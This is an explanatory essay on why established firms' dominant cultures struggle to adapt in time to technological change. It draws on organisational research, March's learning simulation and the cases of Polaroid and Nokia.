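# Whether dominant organisational cultures can adapt in time to rapid technological change

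## The question and the terms it needs

Organisational adaptation is the process by which a company, public agency or other body changes how it works in response to changes around it. Technology has been a central topic in business strategy research since the field began, according to Carter's (2020) review of work on how established firms respond to new technologies, *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation*. Carter suggests that abrupt technological change may be the hardest kind of outside change an established firm faces, and gives artificial intelligence, renewable energy and autonomous vehicles as current examples.

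The question arises because established firms can struggle or fail after a technological change despite their advantages over newcomers. They usually have more money, more engineers and paying customers, and they often hear about a new technology early, sometimes because their own staff invented it. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, describe established firms that go through years of severe financial trouble after such a change, or close. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (2004) draws on several theories of why established firms fail at such moments to explain how some survive.

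An imaginary company makes mechanical pressure gauges for chemical plants. It has sold them for sixty years and leads its market. A small team in its laboratory builds an electronic sensor that does the gauge's job and also sends its readings to a computer. The directors like the demonstration and give the team a generous budget. Twelve years later, electronic sensors have taken most of the market, but the company still earns nearly all its money from mechanical gauges. The leading seller of sensors is a firm founded after the demonstration. The gauge company had intelligent people, enough money and about as early a warning as it could have had.

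The gauge company is an incumbent, a firm already established in a market when a new technology arrives. An incumbent can be any age or size. The sensor firm will be one too when a technology arrives to replace sensors.

### Three levels of culture

Organisational culture is the set of norms, values and unspoken assumptions that members share about how to do their work. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from the social psychologist Edgar Schein. His *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines a culture as the pattern of basic assumptions that a group has worked out while coping with its problems, and that has worked well enough in the past for members to teach it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

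Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, sorts culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them. Artifacts, the most visible level, include buildings, dress, jargon, products, ceremonies and organisation charts. They also include an organisation's published list of values and the processes that make behaviour routine, though a newcomer to the field might expect these to sit deeper. The second level is espoused beliefs and values, the standards members say they hold and the reasons they give for what they do, which are open to debate. The deepest level consists of basic underlying assumptions, which members have stopped debating because they no longer notice them, and anyone who questions one comes across as a foreigner or as crazy.

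Suppose the founder of the gauge company proposed, in the early days, that no gauge leave the building until it was completely finished. Colleagues wanted to ship sooner and make adjustments on site, but the founder won the argument. Rival gauges lost accuracy, customers noticed, and the company's sales grew. Sixty years on, people at the company take it for granted that a product is finished when it ships, and nobody would call this a policy. In Schein's general account, a leader's belief becomes a shared value when acting on it succeeds, then becomes an assumption if the success continues, and members tend to forget that they were ever unsure.

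Now the directors decide to become a sensor company. They begin with the changes they can see, renaming the firm, knocking down office walls, hiring forty programmers and drawing a new organisation chart. Then they rewrite the stated values and post "speed" and "learning from customers" in the lobby. The sensor's software, like most software, needs frequent correction after customers start using it. The quality board puts each correction through the same fourteen-month test as a new gauge, because it regards the sensor as a product and assumes that a product is finished when it ships. The board's members don't think of this as resistance, and they would truthfully say that they support the new strategy.

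Schein complained in the MIT Sloan Management Review article that research on innovation often fails to tell new assumptions from "new artifacts built on old cultural assumptions". The gauge company has produced many such artifacts. Its directors could abolish the fourteen-month test, but that would change one more artifact, and a board that still held the old assumption would probably find other grounds for delay, such as a missing document or the need for one more trial. In his book, Schein gives a psychological explanation. People need a stable picture of how things work, and re-examining a basic assumption disturbs that picture and makes them anxious, so they tend to distort what they see to fit it. For example, when an employee sits quietly at a desk, a manager who assumes that staff are lazy sees loafing, while one who assumes that they are motivated sees someone thinking, and both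 take what they see as confirmation.

An organisation's stated values can differ greatly from how its members behave, even when no one is lying. Schein mentions Hewlett-Packard, which promoted teamwork and management by consensus in its much-praised "HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. An observer who relied only on the company's stated values would have predicted the engineers' behaviour wrongly.

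This scheme is hard to use as evidence, though, because nobody can observe an assumption directly. Schein warns that outsiders who infer assumptions from artifacts alone end up projecting their own reactions, and he recommends working the assumptions out with insiders. Without that work, a writer can blame any failure on an unspoken assumption after the event, even if the firm had run out of cash.

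Gordon (1991), in *Industry Determinants of Organizational Culture*, disagrees with Schein on two points. Schein treats assumptions as the essence of a culture and the other levels as reflections of it, whereas Gordon considers every level an important part of the culture. Gordon also doubts that assumptions always grow out of a firm's own successes, and argues that many come with the industry. For example, people at an electric utility will assume that customers need uninterrupted power, no matter who founded the firm or when. They will not seriously consider selling electricity elsewhere at a higher price if local customers might lose supply. Gordon notes that the regulator would not allow this either, so culture is not the only constraint. If he is right, replacing the chief executive may achieve little, because a successor who has spent a career in the same industry will probably bring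 the same assumptions. Gordon thinks that environmental changes large enough to invalidate such assumptions are fairly rare. When one happens, he expects a firm to need very large changes of personnel.

Most organisations of any size have more than one culture. Engineering, marketing and manufacturing departments often develop their own, and Gordon points out that these subcultures may be compatible with the dominant culture or conflict with it. The dominant culture is the one whose norms determine which work earns promotion and money. In the gauge company's laboratory, people already work in the new way. They ship rough versions and fix them later, and they think the fourteen-month test is absurd. But former gauge engineers chair the budget committee and write the performance reviews, so the laboratory's example changes very little. Culture strength is separate from dominance and refers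 to how widely members agree on the dominant norms and how firmly they hold to them.

A routine is a way of doing a task that an organisation repeats without deciding afresh each time, such as the fourteen-month test. The test is described in a manual, but the belief that makes it feel necessary isn't written down anywhere. A routine can also continue without that belief. The quality board might keep the test because its members believe in it, or because nobody has got round to replacing the forms, and a manager trying to get rid of it would need to know which.

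### When new technology destroys old skills

A technological discontinuity is a change in technology large enough to make existing skills or products much less valuable. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson gave the best-known account in 1986. In a passage quoted by Rothaermel and Hill, they describe a discontinuity as an advance so great that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". It may be a new class of product, a fundamental improvement to an existing product, or a radically better way of making one. A cheaper mechanical gauge does not qualify, because a rival can match it by making its own gauge cheaper.

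Tushman and Anderson then divided discontinuities by their effect on incumbents' know-how. A competence-enhancing discontinuity builds on that know-how, while a competence-destroying one requires new skills and knowledge both to develop the product and to make it. Either can make a product line obsolete, but they affect the people who made it differently. If a new alloy made mechanical gauges a hundred times more accurate, the old models would be obsolete, but the same machinists would build the new ones. The electronic sensor requires circuit designers and programmers, so a machinist's thirty years of experience would be of little use.

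As an example of competence destruction, Rothaermel and Hill recall that the leadership of the electronics industry turned over completely when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and again in the next shift, to semiconductors. Electronic calculators did even wider damage to the makers of electromechanical ones. They made the old engineering obsolete, and because they were reliable enough to need no servicing and simple enough to sell through ordinary office-equipment shops, the incumbents' repair and sales networks lost their value too.

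The outcome is different when the surrounding business keeps its value. Economists use the term complementary assets for what a firm needs, besides the invention itself, to sell it, such as factories, service staff and a reputation with buyers. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which had the standing with hospitals that EMI lacked. Rothaermel and Hill tested the idea on four industries over 26 years, all of them hit by competence-destroying change. Their results broadly supported their prediction that incumbents as a group would do worse where newcomers could buy the complementary assets on the open market, and better where those assets were specialised and hard to copy. Pharmaceutical companies are the standard example of incumbents doing better, since many formed alliances with the biotechnology firms whose methods threatened their own research.

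*From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two discontinuities in the discovery of cancer drugs, further qualifies the 1986 distinction. It argues that one needs to know about both the loss of old skills and how readily incumbents can gain access to new ones.

The gauge company looks better placed in this light than its twelve bad years suggest. Plant managers trust its name, which would help it sell sensors as well as gauges. It could hire people with the skills it lacked, and the forty programmers it hired brought some of those skills. The technology alone does not explain the bad years.

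### Able, willing and in time

A company said to have "failed to adapt" may have been unable to change, chosen not to change, or finished changing too late. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these cases. Utterback (1993), for example, refers to new skills that established firms are either unable or unwilling to master, which groups the first two cases together.

Scholars disagree about whether organisations can change at all. O'Reilly and Tushman describe two camps. One holds that organisations do adapt. The other holds that they are inert, and that an industry changes mainly because new organisations replace old ones.

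Carter distinguishes the capacity to adapt from the choice to use it. Capacity is a resource that exists before any particular threat appears and could serve against many threats. It includes a strong research department and experience of earlier changes, but it has no effect until managers decide to use it. They make that choice once a specific threat has arrived. They have to identify the threat, judge how urgent it is and whether the firm could respond well, compare that with what rivals could do, and then decide if, when and how to act. They can later revise or reverse the decision.

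Carter complains that most of the research skips this step. A typical study measures the traits of firms before a discontinuity and relates them to profits or survival many years afterwards. Carter cites Rothaermel and Hill's work as an example, since it links financial strength and research capability beforehand to later returns on assets and equity. Such a correlation can show that richer firms come through better, but not whether they decided sooner, decided more wisely, or just had enough money to survive a run of bad decisions. The complaint seems fair, but Carter offers a review and an argument with no new data, and so does not establish that choices matter more than resources.

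Culture bears on both capacity and choice. Carter lists organisational inertia among the theories that bear on capacity, and the mental frames of decision-makers among the influences on choice. The gauge company's belief about finished products slows the quality board, which reduces what the company can do. It also shapes how the directors see the sensor, perhaps as an unfinished gauge.

A company can also be right not to adapt. The directors might have calculated that mechanical gauges would sell for another fifteen years, closed the laboratory and paid the profits out to shareholders. For a decade, that company would look much like the one that tried to adapt and failed, and an outsider could tell them apart only from a record of what the directors knew and decided.

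The remaining term is time. Carter treats timing as one of the choices, the decision about when to act. Managers largely control when a firm starts to adapt, but whether it finishes soon enough depends on how fast both the firm and its environment change. If the gauge company needs six years to turn itself into a sensor company, it will be in time if customers take fifteen years to switch but late if they take three, even with the same people and culture. Researchers call an organisation structurally inert when it reorganises much more slowly than its environment changes. The interval to measure is the adaptation lag, which runs from the first usable warning to changed practice in daily work.

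Organisations have to adapt to prevent accidents as well as to win customers, which has been the subject so far. This separate task falls to what specialists call safety culture, the part of an organisation's culture that governs how it treats hazards, warnings and dissent. Avoided accidents are harder to see than lost sales. When a plant switches to a rival's sensors, the gauge company's sales director sees the missing order within the month. When a new shield in the test bay stops a fragment that would have hit someone, it may leave a dent. But when a better procedure keeps the gauge from bursting at all, staff log an ordinary test.

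## How a shared culture holds behaviour steady

Most new engineers at the gauge company come to believe within a few years that a product is finished when it ships, although nobody orders them to. Ordinary hiring, training and promotion are enough to produce this shared belief.

Suppose two engineers apply for one job. The first describes the eight months she spent removing the last defect from a valve. The second describes a device he shipped in six weeks and then corrected eleven times. The interviewers have spent their careers building gauges, so they think she is conscientious and he is careless, and they hire her. In her first year she suggests sending a customer an early version of a gauge, and a colleague kindly tells her that the company doesn't work like that. Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues (2014), in *Parsing organizational culture*, treat members' willingness to correct one another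 in this way as a sign that they hold a norm intensely. Ten years later, none of her gauges has come back for repair. The company promotes her, and she begins interviewing applicants herself.

The interviewers wanted a careful engineer and hired one, and the promotion is also hard to fault. But each round of hiring and promotion leaves the company with fewer people who have ever worked another way, and the people who now do the hiring are those who fitted in best.

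The company gains a good deal from this, because no employment contract can cover every situation that staff will meet. *Set in Stone*, a study of the origins and persistence of corporate culture, gives the arrival of Covid-19 as an example. It also sets out an argument by the economists David Kreps and Eric Van den Steen that shared beliefs and values fill the gap. Managers can then delegate more and monitor less, and staff may be more satisfied and work harder. At the gauge company, a technician on the night shift finds a hairline scratch that the manual doesn't mention. She holds the gauge back without ringing her supervisor, who would have decided the same. Thousands of such decisions give the company a consistent product with few supervisors.

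A shared culture also leaves a company short of dissenting observations. The engineer who corrected his device eleven times could have told the company that his customers hardly minded, but he works elsewhere. Employees who notice something similar may not mention it. Chatman and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologists Charlan Nemeth and Barry Staw that strong norms lead people to adopt the dominant view, or at least to affirm it in front of their peers. This can happen without fear, although fear can also silence people, as it did at Nokia.

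### March's simulation

James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford, built a computer model of this trade-off in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He called refining and applying what an organisation already knows exploitation, and searching and experimenting exploration. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same money and time. The returns from exploitation usually come sooner and are more certain, so an organisation that learns from its results will tend to do more of it. Practice then makes the familiar activity even more rewarding. March warns that an organisation can become so good at an inferior method that it never takes up a better one in which it would be a beginner.

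His simulation contains a reality, a group of people and an organisational code. Reality is a list of 30 questions, each with a true answer of 1 or −1, which the program sets at random. Each of 50 people starts with random beliefs about the questions, and may also hold a 0, meaning no opinion. The code stands for the beliefs embodied in the organisation's procedures, norms and rules. It starts with 0 on every question. In each period the program does the following:

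1. It compares each person's beliefs with the code. Where the code has an opinion and the person's belief differs, the person switches to the code's answer with probability p1. March calls p1 the effectiveness of socialisation.
2. It picks out the people who are right on more questions than the code is. March calls them the superior group.
3. On each question where most of the superior group disagree with the code, it changes the code to their answer with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k. Here p2 is the rate at which the code learns from people, and k is the number of people in the superior group who disagree with the code on that question minus the number who agree with it.

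The formula works as if the code had k separate chances to change, each succeeding with probability p2. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p2)^k, so the chance of a change is 1 − (1 − p2)^k. People and the code learn at the same time, so the code may be moving towards someone's opinion while that person is giving it up.

In a smaller example with ten questions instead of 30, the code is right on five but wrong about whether customers will accept a product that needs correcting later. Four engineers are each right on seven questions, so they form the superior group. On the question about corrections, three of them disagree with the code and one agrees, so k is 3 − 1, or 2. If p2 is 0.5, the probability that the code changes in this period is 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

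Now suppose that the code doesn't change and one of the three dissenters adopts its belief. He is still right on six questions, so he stays in the superior group, but the group is now split two against two. That makes k zero, so the code has no chance of changing. If nothing else changes, the dissenters can't regain their majority, because people in this version of the model only move towards the code. Once the remaining dissenters adopt its belief too, there is no disagreement left for the first or third step to act on, so the company keeps the wrong belief permanently.

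In *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, the physicist Hang-Hyun Jo (2024) works out the odds for a simpler version of March's model with a single true-or-false belief. The code starts out wrong, and everyone agrees with it except one person, who is right. People learn from the code at rate p, and the code learns from people at rate q. In each period the code takes up the dissenter's view with probability q. If it doesn't, the dissenter gives in with probability p, and the correct view is lost. If neither happens, the next period begins from the same position. Over all periods, the dissenter's view prevails with probability q/(p + q − pq).

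With q at 0.5, the correct view wins about 91% of the time if p is 0.1, 67% if p is 0.5, and 53% if p is 0.9. The number of other employees doesn't affect these odds, since they already agree with the code and so cannot change it. Jo also points out that fast socialisation does lasting harm only when the code is wrong, because when the code is right everyone ends up with the correct view anyway, and faster socialisation gets them there sooner.

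### Slow learners, newcomers and a changing world

March ran his full model 80 times at each setting and measured knowledge as the share of questions answered correctly. Organisations that socialised people slowly ended up with more knowledge, because slow learners stayed different for long enough that the code could learn from them. Slow socialisation combined with a fast-learning code gave the best results by far.

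But when socialisation was fast, a code that changed more slowly did better. In Jo's version, by contrast, a faster code always helps. The results probably differ because the code in March's model copies false beliefs along with true ones. A person whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's overall can still be wrong on a particular question, which cannot happen in a model with only one question.

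March also mixed fast learners (p1 = 0.9) with slow learners (p1 = 0.1). At the same average rate, a mixed organisation ended up knowing more than one where everyone learned at the same speed. Along the way, the slow learners supplied most of the improvement, while the fast learners got most of the benefit. March saw this as a difficulty because individuals have no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly. At the gauge company, an engineer who keeps arguing for early versions may eventually improve the company's beliefs, but she won't get a better result in her next performance review for doing so.

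New staff are another source of difference. March gave each person a fixed chance of leaving in each period and replaced leavers with people whose beliefs were random. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, so turnover lowered individuals' average knowledge. Yet moderate turnover improved the code when socialisation was fast, because a few newcomers happened to be right where the code was wrong. When socialisation was slow, the organisation already had enough variety, and turnover made the code worse. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organisations to the simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helps and offsets some of the damage from fast socialisation.

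These benefits depend on who joins. March notes that hiring people whose beliefs are already close to the code would greatly weaken the effect, and the gauge company's interviewers did this when they chose the engineer with the valve. Who leaves should matter too. People leave at random in the model, but if dissenters leave first, turnover could reduce the variety of opinion. That possibility is relevant to staff departures at AI developers.

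March then let the true answers change. Each had a 2% chance of flipping per period, which for 30 questions means about three changes every five periods. With p1 and p2 both at 0.5 and no turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance. As people and the code came to agree, they lost the means of correcting their errors, while the true answers kept changing. March observes that the capacity for change drops below the rate of change in the environment even before everyone agrees. An organisation at that point is still learning and might well look adaptable, but it is already falling behind. When a tenth of the staff left in each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout.

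The model understates a company's ability to adapt in one way and overstates it in another. Nobody in the model ever observes reality, whereas people in a real company see sales fall and may reconsider. But the program always correctly identifies which people are better informed than the code, which a real board of directors can't always do.

There are also doubts about the original program. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, revisited March's study and argued for rebuilding such models from the published text alone. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, cites their work as a case in which the original code helped to locate its faulty sections. He adds that a 2018 study reversed an important result of March's by allowing for a lower level of collective human capital. Jo's results do not depend on March's program, so the claims about slow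 socialisation and permanent error are better supported than the exact shape of March's curves.

### Steady results in steady industries

If a shared culture makes people act alike, a firm with a strong culture should have steadier results than its competitors. Sorensen (2002), in *The strength of corporate culture and the reliability of firm performance*, tested this on firms from a wide range of industries. He expected strong-culture firms to be good at incremental change but to struggle in volatile conditions.

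The data came from a 1992 study of 207 Fortune 500 firms by John Kotter and James Heskett. They measured the strength of a firm's culture by asking outsiders whether its managers often referred to a house style of working, whether it had a published creed that it pressed managers to live by, and whether it ran on policies older than the current chief executive's own. Sorensen's measures of performance included operating cash flow, which he calculated as annual sales less the cost of goods sold, selling and administrative expenses, and the yearly change in inventory.

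Firms with strong cultures had less variable performance in relatively stable environments, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. Chatman and colleagues describe the result as less reliable and ultimately weaker performance in turbulent conditions, whereas Sorensen claims in the abstract only that the reliability advantage disappeared.

Reliability is also different from success. A firm that earns 10 million dollars in each of three years is steadier than one that earns 4, 16 and 10 million, although their averages are the same. In a second model in March's 1991 article, organisations compete to come first. Against a single rival, only a firm's average performance matters. As the number of rivals grows, the variability of its performance matters more, because the winner will probably be a firm that has had an exceptional result. A steady firm is less likely to come last among many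 competitors, but also less likely to come first. The gauge company's consistency served it well against two or three other gauge makers, but might count against it if fifty start-ups are competing to set the standard for sensors and only the best will survive.

The measure of culture strength is a weak point in Sorensen's study. He acknowledged that it does not directly capture how far people inside a firm agree. Outsiders rating a well-known firm may also credit it with a strong culture because it is successful. The question about creeds is especially doubtful. Schein's account of engineers at Hewlett-Packard, one of Kotter and Heskett's firms, has already shown how far behaviour there could differ from the "HP Way". *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance*, published in the Journal of Financial Economics, found that the values companies proclaim appear irrelevant to their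 performance, but that firms performed better where employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical.

### When the shared norm is to adapt

Chatman and colleagues think much of the disagreement about strong cultures comes from lumping three properties together. The content of a norm is what people are expected to do. The other two properties, consensus and intensity, make up the strength of a culture. Consensus is measured across a broad set of norms, and intensity is measured for one norm at a time. A company can have intensity without consensus, as when people in manufacturing care passionately about detail and people in research don't care about it at all. If everybody knows what top management values but nobody minds when a colleague ignores it, the company has consensus without intensity.

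They mainly argue that people can follow the same norm and behave very differently. Intel encouraged what it called "constructive confrontation", and employees who followed this norm argued with one another and challenged current practice. An outsider might have mistaken the arguments for evidence of a weak culture, even though the employees agreed that they should argue.

To test the idea, the researchers surveyed employees of large American technology firms in 2009 and compared the answers with the firms' finances in 2012. The informants were graduates of three West Coast business schools. Each sorted 54 short descriptions, such as "fast moving" and "being precise", into nine categories, from least to most characteristic of the employer. Only two descriptions could go in each of the extreme categories, so an informant could not rate every description as highly characteristic. The survey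 drew 880 responses from 56 firms. The researchers then dropped firms with too few informants, firms with responses only from overseas staff, and three firms that other companies had acquired, which left 39 for the final test.

The researchers scored consensus by how closely the informants at a firm agreed in their sorting, and the scores ran from 0.40 to 0.97, with an average of 0.82. Descriptions such as risk-taking and being willing to experiment raised a firm's score for the norm of adaptability, while predictability, being careful and "making your numbers" lowered it. Other data suggest that the adaptability scores reflected real differences between firms. Firms with higher scores used more words about creativity and adaptation in their annual reports, and their spending on research and development grew more over the three years.

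The analysis tested whether the value of consensus depended on adaptability, controlling for each firm's size, line of business and 2009 financial results, and for the separate effects of consensus and adaptability. The combination of the two was associated with higher net income and revenue in 2012, with standardised coefficients of 0.30 and 0.20, both significant at the 1% level. The coefficient for operating cash flow was 0.34, but it was significant only at the 10% level. With the combination included, the model explained about 7 percentage points more of the variation between firms in net income and in cash flow, and about 3 points more in revenue.

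Firms that prized adaptability more intensely did better when consensus was high and worse when it was low. The researchers had not predicted the second result, and they suggest that people in low-consensus firms were making uncoordinated attempts to adapt. The gauge company might have looked like this to an informant after its relaunch, when programmers rushed out corrections and a quality board held each one for fourteen months.

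The findings come from only 39 firms in one industry over one three-year period. Strong finances might also lead people to agree more about their culture and take more risks. The researchers checked this by using financial results from 2006 to 2008 to predict the combination of consensus and adaptability. Only one of nine such tests was significant, which makes reverse causation less likely, though they accept that their design cannot establish causation.

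Another weakness of the consensus score is that it generally rises with the number of informants. It uses the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliable a group's combined ranking is. If the average correlation between two informants' rankings is 0.2, the formula gives about 0.67 for eight informants and 0.88 for thirty. The number of informants varied widely from firm to firm, so some of the differences in measured consensus may reflect how many people answered the survey. This kind of survey also records norms that employees can recognise in a list of descriptions, so it would probably miss the assumptions that, on Schein's account, members have stopped noticing.

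Sorensen's findings and those of Chatman and colleagues could both be right. He studied how much a firm's performance varied, while they studied how much it improved, and a firm can improve a great deal over three years even if its results are very uneven along the way. He also had no information about the norms of the strong cultures in his data. Chatman and colleagues suggest that his data mixed firms whose norms favoured uniform behaviour, such as U.S. Air and Quaker Oats, with more adaptable ones, such as DuPont and Pfizer. His finding for volatile industries would then be an average over two kinds of firm that probably fared differently. This is plausible, but they sorted the firms after the event and without measuring their norms. Their own sample can't show how stable industries compare, because every firm in it belonged to a fast-changing one.

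Their result is also compatible with March's model, in which people agree or disagree about facts. Employees can all accept that they should challenge the prevailing view and still disagree about whether customers want electronic sensors. Such a norm might make newcomers slower to give up their own opinions, or the company quicker to take them seriously, and March found that the two together produced the most knowledge. Chatman and colleagues did not measure either rate, so the link is a guess.

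Another study gives their finding mixed support. Kotrba et al. (2012) examined how consistency, a trait close to what others call culture strength, combines with adaptability and two other traits. Firms that were both consistent and adaptable had higher sales growth and a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets. But for return on assets, the interaction between consistency and the other traits was negative. Experiments cost money before they earn any, which might explain why the results for growth and current profitability differ. Directors could therefore judge the same culture a success or a drain on earnings, depending on which figure they watch.

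## Why warnings are missed or misread

Employees of a real company hear news from outside it, unlike the people in March's simulation. At the gauge company, some employees learned about rival sensors years before sales fell.

In the third year after the laboratory's demonstration, a saleswoman visits a chemical plant that has bought the company's gauges for decades. The maintenance manager shows her a start-up's electronic sensor and mentions that he will fit nothing else on his next production line. Somebody who controls a budget needs to hear this, but her visit report only has boxes for orders, complaints and delivery dates, and nobody is responsible for asking what customers are buying elsewhere. If she tells her regional office anyway, the news may stay there, because the sales staff and the laboratory never meet. Her manager could take it to the directors, but he has promised them a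 record year and remembers that the last person who brought them a poor forecast suffered for it.

Suppose he warns the directors anyway, and they believe everything he says. They know that most of the company's profit comes from recalibrating its gauges every year. Since the sensor needs no recalibration, they conclude that nobody can make money from it and that the start-up will soon be bankrupt, so they do nothing.

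If a warning has an 80% chance of getting past each of these four obstacles, independently of the others, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting past all four. Polaroid and Nokia were both good at looking for warnings, but even a market-research department that made sure somebody was always looking would raise that chance only to 51%.

### Polaroid and the profit from film

Polaroid made instant cameras, which produced a finished print within minutes. From the late 1940s to the late 1970s its sales grew by about 23% a year, enough to multiply them roughly 500 times over thirty years. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses the company to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt. Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Polaroid* (2009), summarise much of that account.

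Over those thirty years, managers came to believe that long, expensive research led to great products and that great products created their own demand, so they saw little point in asking customers what they wanted. The SX-70 camera of 1972, for example, took eight and a half years and 500 million dollars to develop. Managers also believed that the money was in film. Polaroid sold cameras to sell film, as a razor company sells razors to sell blades. Enterprise Garage's *Case Study*, a blog's retelling of the article, puts the profit margin on film as high as 70%.

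Polaroid saw digital photography coming. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digital imaging accounted for more than 40% of its research spending by 1989 and about two thirds by 1996. This research produced major technical advances. According to Enterprise Garage, Polaroid had a camera of about one megapixel in the early 1990s but began selling it only in 1996, when some 40 other companies were already in the market.

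Polaroid's belief in ambitious research helped its engineers develop digital imaging, which was the sort of technical challenge the company enjoyed. But its belief in film worked against selling what they made. Digital cameras use no film, so they looked like a poor business to managers who judged products by the film they would sell.

Helios, a system for printing medical images, fit the belief much better because hospitals would have to keep buying film for it. Enterprise Garage reports that Helios received up to four times as much money as the consumer digital camera. It also says Polaroid gave the job of selling Helios to the team that dealt with Kmart and Walmart, over the engineers' objections. Polaroid introduced the system to radiologists in 1989, but according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, it did not ship the large-format printer until the end of 1995.

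In the 1990s Polaroid hired about 300 digital imaging engineers from outside. According to the blog, nearly all of them had left within five years, so the company had little time to learn from them. In 1997 established products still brought in more than 90% of Polaroid's revenue.

In the 1980s managers revised one of the two beliefs, accepting that market studies were useful and creating a group to do them. The attachment to prints lasted longer. Before Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001, its chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, presented two new technologies that he said would revolutionise the step "from pixels to prints", as InternetNews reported in *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*. The company planned to keep running the old film business for its margins and cash, according to WhatTheyThink's *Polaroid Announces Revolutionary Digital Printing Technologies*.

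*Cognition and Capabilities* (2013), a research review, concludes that a firm's skills may be useless unless its managers see how those skills fit the outside world. Polaroid is a good example, though its managers were partly right about film. Film did earn more than cameras, and they had reason to fear competing with Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi. Their mistake was to expect that people would keep wanting prints. Some of them may have understood that digital cameras would sell and doubted only that the profits would ever replace those from film. If they were right, an earlier launch might not have saved the company. A single case can show that managers' beliefs affected which products got money, but not that different beliefs would have led them to a profitable business.

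### Opportunities that seem to belong to someone else

Managers may also pass over an opportunity because it doesn't look like the kind of thing their company does. In *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*, Tripsas (2009) defines an organisation's identity as what insiders and outsiders perceive as core to it. An identity brings norms, which are shared beliefs about how such an organisation may legitimately behave. Tripsas calls a technology that departs from these expectations "identity-challenging".

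She argues that people notice events that bear on their company's identity and interpret them in light of it, so they can miss a technology that falls outside it. The firm she studied saw itself as a digital photography company, which suggests that firms with newer products can have this problem too.

At the gauge company, a plant manager asks a salesman whether someone could monitor all his sensors remotely and call him when a reading looks wrong. The company employs people who could do this, and the work would pay well. But the salesman thinks of his employer as a maker of instruments, so he apologises, suggests a security firm, and doesn't record the request. A second plant manager wants the same service but never mentions it, because it wouldn't occur to him to ask a gauge maker. None of the directors has heard of the idea, so they haven't had a chance to accept or reject it.

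This makes the effect of identity hard to study. Polaroid's belief in film shows up in its budgets and launch dates, but the gauge company's files would contain no record of either plant manager's wish.

### Nokia's two fears

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34%, while Apple's had risen from 3% to 16%. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) set out to explain Nokia's decline. Between November 2012 and February 2014 they conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts. They inferred fear when people described possible harm to themselves that they didn't feel able to control.

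Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had a fairly good specification. The news easily reached the top of the company. A middle manager pointed out in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens in development. The chief executive agreed, forwarded the message to his subordinates and asked them to act. A colleague recalled that the chief executive then raised the subject at every executive meeting. Vuori and Huy therefore reject the idea that Nokia failed only because its leaders kept an outdated view of the market.

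Nokia's top managers were mainly afraid of competitors and shareholders. One said that his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would use an operating system derived from the one on Apple's computers. Nokia's own system, Symbian, was difficult to work with, and its planned replacement, MeeGo, was years away. But the managers were afraid to say so publicly, because people might stop buying Symbian phones. After Apple introduced the iPhone, Nokia's chief executive told the press that he had seen nothing that required the company to change its thinking.

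Nokia's middle managers heard these reassurances too, and many already thought their products were better. Several dismissed the iPhone as a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection that Nokia offered. Top managers conveyed their alarm to them mostly by setting deadlines.

Middle managers were much more afraid of people inside the company than outside it. They described a chairman, chief executive until 2006, who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Reorganisations forced people to reapply for their own jobs, and few other employers in Finland could offer comparable ones. Managers also avoided criticising other units because those units might retaliate at the next meeting.

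Together, the two fears led to over-optimistic reports. Typically, a software manager would say that a deadline was too short, a top manager would insist on it, and the software manager would give way. A manager who kept objecting lost some of his responsibilities, because somebody else always promised to do the work in time. Units that expected to be late kept quiet, hoping another unit would have to admit a delay first. One manager recalled a supervisor telling him to move the points on a chart to make progress look better before it went to more senior executives. The top managers had little expertise in software, so they couldn't judge a prototype for themselves.

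One top manager explained how these reports affected decisions. Phones came out one or two years late, but people in meetings always described them as a month or two from completion. Nobody would start a six-month improvement to Symbian if it meant delaying a phone that seemed almost ready. If someone had told executives at the outset that the phone was eighteen months away, they could have fitted in the improvement with a year to spare. Instead, developers kept patching the old system. Nokia's first touch-screen phone appeared about a year and a half late, and the N97, which was supposed to beat the iPhone in 2009, was so bad that it surprised top managers. In February 2011 a new chief executive turned to Microsoft for software, and Microsoft later bought the phone business.

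Nokia's leaders received the warning about Apple but not the equally important one about their own software. The company's engineers and middle managers had that information, but each had a reason to soften it before passing it on.

Vuori and Huy asked whether managers had kept quiet out of self-interest. One replied that he had known a late admission would hurt him more than an early one, and compared his silence to putting off a visit to the dentist. If he was right about himself, harsher penalties for hiding problems would probably have made him hide them for longer.

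Fear can't be the whole explanation. The feared chairman had also run Nokia from 1992 to 2006, when it was far more successful. Vuori and Huy note that Steve Jobs frightened Apple's managers too, but he followed the iPhone's development so closely that they would have struggled to mislead him. Nokia had become strong when phone makers competed on radio technology, but the iPhone made software decisive. One of the few informants who doubted the study's account had worked on radio technology before 2007 and had not seen such misleading exchanges there. Fear probably did the most damage once frightened people were reporting on work their superiors didn't understand.

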